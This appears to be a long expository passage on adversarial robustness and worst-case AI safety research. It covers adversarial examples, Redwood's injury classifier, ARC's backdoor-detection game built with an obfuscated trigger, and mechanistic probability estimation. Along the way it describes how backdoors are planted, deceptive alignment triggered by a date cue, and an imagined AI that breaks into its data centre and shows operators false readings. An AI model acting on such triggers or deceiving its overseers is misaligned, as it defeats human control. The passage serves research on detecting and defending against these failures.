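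| Backdoors hidden in the weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Lattice problems or finding planted cliques, depending on the training method | The proof for that method would fail, and a test might exist |
| Backdoors in deeper networks (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Lattice problems | Outsiders might find similar pairs of inputs, but still couldn't detect the tampering |
| Limits of fast filters | Solving certain puzzles ahead of time | A fast filter might exist |
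| Proofs of greatest common divisors | Nothing | No change |
| Soundness of prover-estimator debate | Nothing | No change, though lies about factors would be easier to expose |

Most of the results that assume certain problems are computationally hard are unfavorable to AI safety researchers, so a mathematical breakthrough that broke encryption might make some of their work easier. It would remove the proof that no efficient test can find a backdoor, but researchers would still have to invent one.

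## Adversarial attacks as a test, and what they say about ordinary inputs

Nobody can prove that a large neural network in everyday use will withstand every efficient attacker, so researchers usually attack the model themselves and count how often they succeed. Much of this work goes back to a 2013 discovery about image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "cat". Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a good classifier labelled correctly and changed them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and the classifier then labelled them wrongly. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example.

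One remedy is to train the model on the worst inputs an adversary could produce. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside an average:

choose θ to minimise E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a picture from the data, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The adversary chooses the change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ can't exceed ε. A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and one common measure of size is the largest change to any one number. A usual limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that computers use for brightness. The permitted pictures form a small "ball" around the original.

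The adversary chooses how to change each test picture but doesn't choose the pictures. The usual score, robust accuracy, is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly under every permitted change. If a model labels 95 out of 100 pictures correctly and an adversary can make it mislabel 35 of those, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Each of the 60 has a worst-case guarantee, but the score is an average over pictures, so the other 40 might all be of one kind, such as bicycles. In smoothed analysis, the adversary instead chooses the input, which is then changed slightly at random, and the score is the average over those random changes for the worst input.

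On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best ordinary models label more than 99% of test pictures correctly. Robust training lowers that accuracy. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model that scored about 94% on unchanged pictures and about 74% against an adversary that could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range. The second score was roughly three points better than the previous record. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data, and estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some changes within the limit alter a picture so much that its old label no longer fits.

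Such scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Finding the strongest possible attack is intractable for most networks, so testers use an approximate search, and a better search may lower the score. This has happened often. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 defences published at leading conferences that later attacks got past. For some models, a mathematical certificate gives a lower bound. If a model still classifies 74 of 100 pictures correctly under attack and a certificate covers 40, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 74%. In practice the gap is large.

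### Why the adversary gets only a small ball

Without a limit on how much an adversary can change a picture, it could replace a cat with a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. If the limit is small enough, researchers can assume that the correct label stays the same, so a program can score every attack without anyone looking at the pictures. Laboratories that use the same pictures and the same limit can also compare their results.

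*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. It also holds attackers to the limits set by the threat model. Someone who fools a model with a larger change to the input than its designers allowed for has learned something useful about the model, but hasn't refuted the designers' claim.

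Researchers study adversarial attacks for three reasons. Some expect a real attacker, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. Others want to know how badly a system could behave when accidents are unpredictable and random testing would miss very rare failures. If a powerful adversary can't cause a failure on purpose, chance probably won't cause one either. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which researchers may want to test against worst-case situations even if they don't believe anyone would try to make it crash. The third reason is to compare machines with people, since a classifier that beats people on ordinary pictures can do worse than random guessing on pictures that an adversary has slightly altered.

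Only the first motive requires the threat model to resemble a real threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at the papers that claimed this motive and found that well over fifty used the small-ball rules. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and didn't find a convincing one. Their examples suggest that attackers usually have much more freedom:

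| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | No convincing case found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| Anything that looks normal to people | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
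| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Many papers motivated their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply with a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. The distance used to limit an attacker's changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it changes most of the pixel values and usually counts as a large change.

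Carlini and colleagues concede that the small ball is a very limited threat model. They defend robustness inside it as a necessary condition for security, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker who can make both small changes and other kinds. Gilmer and colleagues object to calling the work security research, but they exempt people who study small changes for other reasons. The two papers are compatible, and Ian Goodfellow is an author of both. High robust accuracy, however, is very little evidence that a model is secure. Schwinn and colleagues note that classifiers that do well inside the ball may still fail when someone changes the colours, simulates bad weather or puts an odd object in the scene.

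### How near the nearest error is

The second motive relies on inferring that if an adversary fails, accidents are rare. In practice the adversary usually succeeds, and it is less clear what that implies about unaltered pictures. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the adversary's small changes with large random ones and concluded that both reveal the same underlying errors.

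Think of a picture with n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the model is right on one side of a flat boundary and wrong everywhere on the other side, so that its errors fill a half-space, and let d be the distance from the picture to the boundary. Now add noise to every number independently, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. This gives

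error rate = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Let the numbers run from 0 to 1, let σ be 0.1, and suppose that 1% of the noisy pictures cause errors. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

The noise has a typical length of σ√n. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, that is about 39, or 167 times the distance to the nearest error. The model is still right 99% of the time because nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. An adversary goes straight towards the boundary and succeeds every time if the threat model allows a change slightly longer than 0.23. Spread evenly over the picture, this change would move each number by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step.

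As a model's error rate under noise falls, the boundary moves away from the input only slowly. The error rate under the same noise would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million to put the nearest error at a distance of 0.5, and below 1 in 10²² to put it at a distance of 1. So we should expect an adversary to succeed even against models that almost never fail by chance. We also can't infer the chance of an accident from the adversary's success. If the boundary stayed at 0.23 but the noise were half as strong, the model would make an error about once in 600,000 tries instead of once in 100.

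Real errors don't have to fill a half-space, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers every other shape. If 1% of the noisy versions of a picture cause errors, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. The theorem doesn't cover the clean original, which could in principle be far from any error. In experiments on clean pictures, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors at about the distances that the half-space formula predicts. They report one exception, a model for handwritten digits that robust training made more resistant to small changes but no better under noise.

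The experiments in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) fit this account. Random changes to a picture altered its label only after many attempts, and only when they were much larger than the smallest adversarial change to that picture. This is a problem for methods that certify a model's robustness by testing it on random noise, because the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

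### Fog, compression and new photographs

If adversarial and random errors have a common source, robust training should also help with ordinary damage to pictures. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, each at five strengths. Robust training improved the overall score, as did adding random noise to the training pictures, but both made models worse on fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary model labelled 85.7% of pictures correctly and a robustly trained one 55.3%.

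Testing on random noise also turned out to be an easy way to check claims of robustness. Several published defences that later attacks broke gave no protection against random noise either, so their designers could have found the problem without a clever adversary. Models can also fail badly when there is no adversary. One model trained on noise correctly classified about 57% of very noisy pictures, but only 10% when the same pictures were saved as compressed files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart.

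*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes, such as computer-generated fog, carries over to new photographs and video frames. Models with higher accuracy on the original test tend to do better on new pictures too, so the researchers looked for models that did better on new pictures than their original accuracy predicted. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often gave little or no such advantage. The main thing that did was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap between accuracy on the original test and on new pictures.

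Later results strengthened the case for that exception. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained without an adversary on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It matched an older model's accuracy of 76% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72% and the older model 33%. On unaltered photographs that people had selected because a classifier got them wrong, CLIP scored 77% and the older model 3%. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues traced most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training pictures.

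Robust training does have benefits beyond resistance to small perturbations. Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that robustly trained models often made better starting points for learning new image tasks, despite their lower accuracy. But someone worried about strange camera angles will learn more by testing the model on pictures taken from those angles than by measuring robust accuracy.

### Language models have no obvious ball

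The right label for a picture depends on what it shows, so a picture of a cat must still show a cat after the adversary alters it. A language model shouldn't give instructions for building a bomb whatever the user types, so any input that produces them counts as a successful attack. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that differences like this make problems about language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than those about images, which researchers still haven't solved after a decade.

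"Harmful" has no formal definition. If a user supplies a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the model has produced harmful output, but nobody has learned anything about its weaknesses. Threat models have also broadened, and some researchers now want models that stay safe even if the attacker can retrain them. This would be absurd for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can teach it to give wrong answers.

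Finding the worst input is also harder for language models than for image models. For pictures, automated searches beat people. Text is made of separate words, which can't change by tiny amounts, and skilled people still found attacks on language models that automated searches missed. So when an automated attack fails, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. Schwinn and colleagues point out that researchers have also lost a useful check. With pictures, researchers could remove the limit on the adversary and confirm that the attack then succeeded. If it didn't, something was wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even though they have no such limit to remove.

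Researchers commonly score the results by using another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score only because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score, so testers have to measure usefulness too, but no standard test set covers everything people do with a language model. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make experiments impossible to repeat.

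Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they regard this as average-case progress. They think worst-case security has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful material under attack. They keep that judgement in the version they published in 2026.

Schwinn and colleagues want tests as well defined as those the small ball allowed. They complain that current tests confuse what a model's developers want it to do with whether an attacker can make it do something else. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although certain models will do so for anyone who asks, because nobody trained them not to. Schwinn and colleagues suggest narrower tests, such as whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, which a program can detect. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives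 a secret input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and could compare how well different search methods find it. The secret input would have to be easier to find than the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, or every method would fail.

Schwinn and colleagues also present the case against their own proposal. Companies surround their models with filters and monitoring, which a simplified test leaves out. People studying the real problem have broken leading models with simple changes of wording that automated attacks had missed. Language also gives defenders an opportunity they lacked with pictures, because a filter can check the text of a model's inputs and outputs. These are good reasons for some researchers to keep attacking complete systems. But narrow tests are still useful for finding out whether one search method is better than another, which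 is mostly what Schwinn and colleagues want them for.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In August 2021 Redwood Research began trying to modify a language model that continued stories so that it never described anyone getting injured. Shlegeris described the plan in *Redwood Research's current project*. The modified model also had to write about as well as the original, so that people comparing continuations from the two models would prefer the modified model's about half the time.

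Redwood chose this task because it resembles a more serious one. Developers may someday have a powerful AI that must never deceive them, and a slow, expensive way to check whether any particular action is deceptive. They would then need a fast check that never lets a deceptive action through. In the story project, careful human readers did the slow check and a classifier did the fast one. Shlegeris wasn't sure how literally to take "never", and thought the goal might be a level of reliability that the team could reach only by inventing something new.

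*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of a project that Christiano had proposed. A story model received three sentences and wrote a fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and if it was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and tried again. This very strict threshold hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the model could nearly always write another acceptable continuation.

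The team first trained a classifier on about 166,000 examples from fan fiction. Contractors then tried to write injurious sentences that the classifier would accept, first by hand and later with software that suggested edits. A language model paraphrased the sentences that succeeded. After each of three rounds, the team added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier. The table compares the first and last classifiers and gives 95% confidence intervals for the times.

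| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Average time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Injurious sentences missed in an ordinary sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected in the same sample | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Contractors needed about twice as long to defeat the final classifier, but its performance on ordinary stories hadn't changed noticeably. The ordinary test was too coarse to detect even a large change. Although people had labelled 100,033 sentences for it, a count of two misses is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the ordinary failure rate could have fallen or risen several-fold undetected. The examples that contractors found to fool the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones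 nearly as often, so most of them exploited old weaknesses that training hadn't removed.

Redwood was optimistic at first, reporting that contractors with the software could find a failure for about $8, roughly a thousandth of the cost of random sampling. A reader objected that contractors without the software would also do far better than random sampling. The team compared contractors with and without the software and found that it made them less than twice as fast, though it seemed to help researchers more when they looked for worse failures.

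In a reassessment published later in 2022, the team said that its announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its goal. The system still failed on randomly sampled stories, and adversarial training hadn't made those failures less frequent. One researcher spent about 40 minutes with the software and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

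The team suspected that the doubling in search time overstated the improvement. The classifier might have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks without becoming more reliable on anything else. It hadn't learned much from the attacks in any case, since at a threshold of 50% it classed more than 99% of held-out software-assisted examples as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. Redwood had also told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before. The worst failures were therefore rare in the training data. And because the team seldom updated the classifier while contractors were working, the contractors could reuse the same few tricks.

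This outcome fits Steinhardt's view that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The team identified several mistakes that a second attempt might avoid, so they didn't regard the project as a proper negative result. They took the outcome as evidence that this kind of robustness is unlikely to be easy to achieve.

The most important criticism was that a classifier could fail the task simply because it was too weak to follow the story. When a reader gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, a much larger model, and asked it to work through the text step by step, it identified the injury. The team answered that this was unsurprising, since the researcher had designed the passage to fool a different model. What mattered was how easily someone could make GPT-3 fail by attacking it directly. But the team agreed that a larger classifier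 would have improved the scores without teaching anyone much about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as an AI breaking into its own data centre and showing the operators false readings, require great skill. An AI that can do this already understands what it is doing, so training only has to make it refrain. In the injury task, the contractors had mostly been testing reading comprehension. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, and later largely gave up this line of work.

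## Restricting the adversary: which parts of the problem are treated as hostile

Redwood's contractors could write almost any story, and the breaker in ARC's game may pick any predictor that is consistent and physically possible. Adversaries with that much freedom usually win. Researchers can often get further by limiting the adversary's choices, as smoothed analysis does by adding random noise to the adversary's problem. The results become less useful if the limits are unrealistic.

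### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 Christiano proposed setting sudden catastrophes aside and studying *low-stakes* alignment, in which an AI makes a long series of decisions and a few bad ones aren't enough to do serious harm. In particular, the AI can't seize resources or corrupt its own training before its developers have collected new data and retrained it.

Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can train it on the results. Over T decisions, the AI's total shortfall compared with an aligned AI should be no more than a constant times

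ρ k √T

Suppose a decision can lose at most $1, retraining lags by 100 decisions, and the AI makes 100 million decisions. Ignoring the constant, the permitted shortfall is $1 million, or one cent per decision. If a single decision could lose $1 billion, the permitted shortfall would be $1 quadrillion, which is so large that meeting the goal would be meaningless.

Like the regret bound for Hedge, this bound grows with the square root of T. The inputs may change at any time, and the AI may do badly for a while after each change, but its mistakes do little harm and become training data. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate rare triggers and mainly need a good way to score the decisions the AI actually makes. Christiano acknowledged that this isn't a proof for neural networks, because the theorem about gradient descent covers only convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, with no separate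 dips to get stuck in.

Scoring the decisions could still be hard enough to end in disaster. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, they may approve every one and still lose control. The human simulator from the ELK problem would do just as much damage here, since it exploits people's scoring mistakes.

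Rohin Shah thought the low-stakes assumption was clean because it restricts the AI's environment and not the AI. If researchers assumed instead that the AI is trying to earn its reward, they might credit a training method for good intentions it did nothing to produce. Whether the stakes are low depends mostly on the job. They probably are for an AI that approves $20 refunds, but they aren't for one that administers a company's servers, even if each command looks minor.

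### A trigger drawn at random

Where stakes are high, developers have to worry about a model that behaves well until it meets a rare cue. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from a given class.
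2. Chance draws one input from the distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender's task is easier than finding an undetectable backdoor by inspecting a model, because the defender only has to judge one particular input.

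If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no chance. The attacker could take two functions that disagree on a single input, call either one the original, and use that input as the trigger. The attacker also has to choose the original function, f, before the trigger is drawn. Otherwise f could behave oddly at the trigger, and the backdoored function, f*, could be the same function with the oddity removed.

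With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always wins if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and repeats this many times. The new functions then vote on the given input, and the defender flags the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A training set of 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including one that the attacker altered, and the defender is guaranteed to win at least about 98.5% of the time.

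That method takes exponential time in general. A fast defence exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently, and some classes, such as decision trees, have defences that are faster than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, with an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 branches, the inputs are random bits, and ε is 2^−60. On the trigger, f and f* must use at least 60 questions in total, because the two trees also disagree on any other input that gives the same replies to those questions. But a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions in f, so the defender can count the questions and raise the alarm at 30.

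If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists for circuits of logic gates, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof uses an obfuscator, a program that rewrites other programs without changing what they do. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The attacker's f is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. To make f*, the attacker replaces the key with one that works for every input except the trigger, and hardcodes the wrong bit for the trigger. The right bit would look equally random, so a defender without the original key can't do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with the key could compute the right bit and compare it with the program's output.

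Christiano and colleagues meant the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it believes it is in training, and the attacker in the game corresponds to training. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) explains that an unconstrained attacker always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Assuming a small ε is reasonable, since training would probably remove a difference that showed up often. The random trigger is much harder to justify, because a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning.

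The voting defence is therefore unconvincing outside the game, because it involves training new models, and whatever made the first model deceptive might make the new ones deceptive too. Counting questions in a decision tree doesn't have this weakness, since the count depends on how the function reaches its answer. But nobody has a similar defence for neural networks. The obvious attempt is to monitor each gate of a circuit for patterns of inputs that are rare on ordinary data, and Christiano and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on just one input, in which every pattern occurs at every gate at least an eighth of the time.

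### Suspect weights and trusted data

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the physicist Michael Winer treats the model as a potential adversary, but not nature, which supplies its inputs. Winer argues that gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature that way. He concludes that a developer should never infer how the model behaves on unseen inputs from how it behaved on others, but may use samples to learn what the inputs are like. Analysing the weights could not reveal, for example, how many users want help with homework and how many want advice about relationships.

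Suppose a model's inputs are single numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and the model fails on any number above 4. If the mean is actually zero, the model fails about 3 times in 100,000, so a developer who runs it on 1,000 samples will probably see no failures. The developer can instead use those samples to estimate the mean and work out from the weights where the model fails, which will typically give the failure rate to within about 13%. This accuracy depends on the data following a bell curve even far from the mean, where the developer has no samples.

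This division is harder to apply to data written by other models. A coding assistant, for example, may spend much of its time reading files that other AIs wrote. Random samples of those files are still representative, so they can show what share are in Python. But if another model plants a triggering phrase in one file in a billion, a developer who samples a million files has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Fitting a smooth curve to the ordinary files won't reveal it either. Winer's reason for trusting nature doesn't apply to the other model, since gradient descent shaped its weights too.

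A footnote in Winer's essay makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data, but other data can also be a problem. The assistant's own output may come back to it as input, which makes the data depend on the weights under suspicion. People also write prompts designed to fool models. A more defensible rule would be to trust samples of anything that nobody has optimised against the model or its overseers. When some of the data come from another model, a developer who has that model's weights and training record can analyse both models as one large computation. If the other model belongs to a rival company, the developer can't do this and has to treat part of the data as hostile.

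Infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has a formal way to do that. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs hypotheses that give a probability to everything it might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result:

choose the policy to maximise min E[utility], over all distributions in the set

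The "min" is the choice of an imagined opponent, who controls only what the hypothesis leaves open. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to bet on each bit in a sequence and gets back $1.50 if it guesses right. If its hypothesis is only that every even-numbered bit is 0, it will bet on the even bits and make 50 cents each time. It won't bet on the odd bits, because against this opponent even random guessing would lose an average of 25 cents per bet.

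This allows an agent to learn some regularities in a world too complicated for it to model completely, such as one that contains the agent itself. The agent still has prior probabilities for its hypotheses. If one of them is true and early mistakes can't do permanent damage, the agent can learn, under suitable conditions, to do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. But it may miss opportunities. If the odd bits are all 1s but none of its hypotheses includes this, the agent will never bet on them being 1s.

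For the coding assistant, one such hypothesis is that 99% of files resemble the sample and the other 1% could be anything. The expected loss is then at most 0.99 times the average loss on files like those in the sample, plus 0.01 times the largest possible loss. If those losses are 0.1 and 1,000, the bound is about 10.1, nearly all of it from the other 1%. The developer has to justify the 1% figure, which sampling alone can't do if the hostile files look ordinary.

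### Matching random sampling

If a developer runs a model on N random inputs, the average squared error of the resulting estimate is the variance of a single output divided by N. ARC wants to do at least as well in the same time with a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that predicts a model's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman, calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. For every architecture there should be an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the weights, for which

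average over c of [G(θ, π, c) − E(c)]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of V(c)

Here c is a randomly chosen question about the model, E(c) is the true average output for that question over random inputs, and V(c) is the variance of a single output. G may take about as long as N runs of the model. The principle uses random questions because π could just contain the answer to a fixed one.

In this form the adversary chooses the weights, and an equally powerful helper writes the explanation. In a weaker, average-case form, the weights are random and no explanation is needed. For practical use, ARC wants a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the model trains, in about the time training takes. That could double the cost of training, which Neyman considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe, but the ELK game does not allow the builder that large an increase.

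An explanation could be very valuable when failures are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, its probability is 10^−18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability with about three million runs, whereas sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10^18. But the estimate is this low almost entirely because it assumes independence. If one cue triggers all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

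Winer uses prime factors to illustrate the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimators. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Suppose we check 100 of them and find that λ is +1 for 60 and −1 for 40, so the values add up to 20. The sampling estimate is 20/100, or 0.2. The mechanistic estimator starts from the assumptions that λ averages zero and that its values are uncorrelated. Checking 100 values therefore doesn't change its prediction of zero for the others, and its estimate is 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002.

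If λ behaves like a fair coin, the true average is probably within 0.0001 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far better than sampling. If λ were +1 for every number, sampling would reveal this almost at once, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until somebody supplied an explanation. ARC is betting that there is a short explanation whenever such an assumption fails badly.

Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages zero in the long run. In a footnote written in June 2026, Winer calls the lack of correlation unproven and says it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof, found with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis is equivalent to the sum of λ up to x growing more slowly than x^(1/2 + δ) for every δ above zero. We now know that over long ranges the sum is nearly as small as coin flips would make it, so zero is a very good estimate of the average.

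The proof doesn't establish that the values are uncorrelated, and they aren't independent, since λ(2i) is always −λ(i). The Riemann hypothesis isn't known to imply even that neighbouring values, λ(i) and λ(i + 1), are uncorrelated on average. The hypothesis also allows small biases. If we count upwards from 2, numbers with an even number of prime factors don't take the lead until 906,150,257. With a fair coin, the running count of heads and tails would stay on one side for that long about once in 38,000 attempts. An ideal explanation would include this bias, which comes from known structure in λ.

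### Networks with random weights

ARC has a much more developed result for multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to every resulting number. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw the weights at random and estimate each network's average output over inputs that follow a bell curve.

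The average is easy to compute for a single unit. If a unit computes 3x + 4y from two independent inputs with standard deviation 1, the sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation 5. After ReLU, its average is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.03. In later layers, the units share inputs and no longer follow exact bell curves. The algorithm therefore tracks *cumulants*, which are the means, variances, covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. It approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, and tracks higher orders for more accuracy.

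For networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions in place of ReLU, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of units per layer, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires wide layers and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². In experiments with ReLU and 256 units per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order terms. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the advantage in running time is smaller with the current software. The Alignment Research Center has since started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on the algorithms.

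The method also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that its average output was the probability that a number exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, the estimates had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities that small. Wu and colleagues also used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one. This worked, but a little less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent.

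All these results are averages over random weights. Random networks are typical of their architecture but not of the networks people deploy, which have been trained. Training gives the weights the kind of structure that the algorithm assumes is absent.

### Turning the worst case into an average one

Winer hopes to close the gap between typical instances and trained networks by describing a trained network as an ordinary result of an unusual process. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning method, together with the random numbers used in training, therefore determines all its weights. These weights look very strange as a random draw from all possible weights, but normal as the output of that program. If an explanation could capture the process, an estimator that works on typical instances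 might work on AlphaZero too. Rerunning the program would take far too long, so the explanation would also need longer descriptions that are quicker to use.

Obfuscation is the main reason ARC doesn't expect to find such explanations in the finished weights. No feasible analysis of an obfuscated network would reveal more than its inputs and outputs. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographer's obfuscator, but trained networks are already very hard to read. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it, much as a defender in the backdoor game would see the key by watching the attacker work.

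This plan keeps the adversary but denies it secrecy. It offers little help to a developer who downloads a model without its training record, or who trains a model to imitate another whose history is unknown. The plan is also far from complete. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

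### Estimating very small probabilities

ARC wants mechanistic estimators mainly to estimate the probability of catastrophes too rare to show up in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not trigger the bad behaviour, because other details won't fit. With a good estimator, instead of writing a convincing article, a tester could randomise the president's name and any other details they were unsure about, so that a tiny share of the articles would happen to be convincing. The estimator might then find the dangerous branch in the model and give it a probability, and developers could train the model to reduce it. Adversarial training is the special case in which someone has to find an actual input that triggers the behaviour.

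Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and drew each token (piece of text) in the input independently. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model ranking a chosen token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They established the true probabilities with very large samples.

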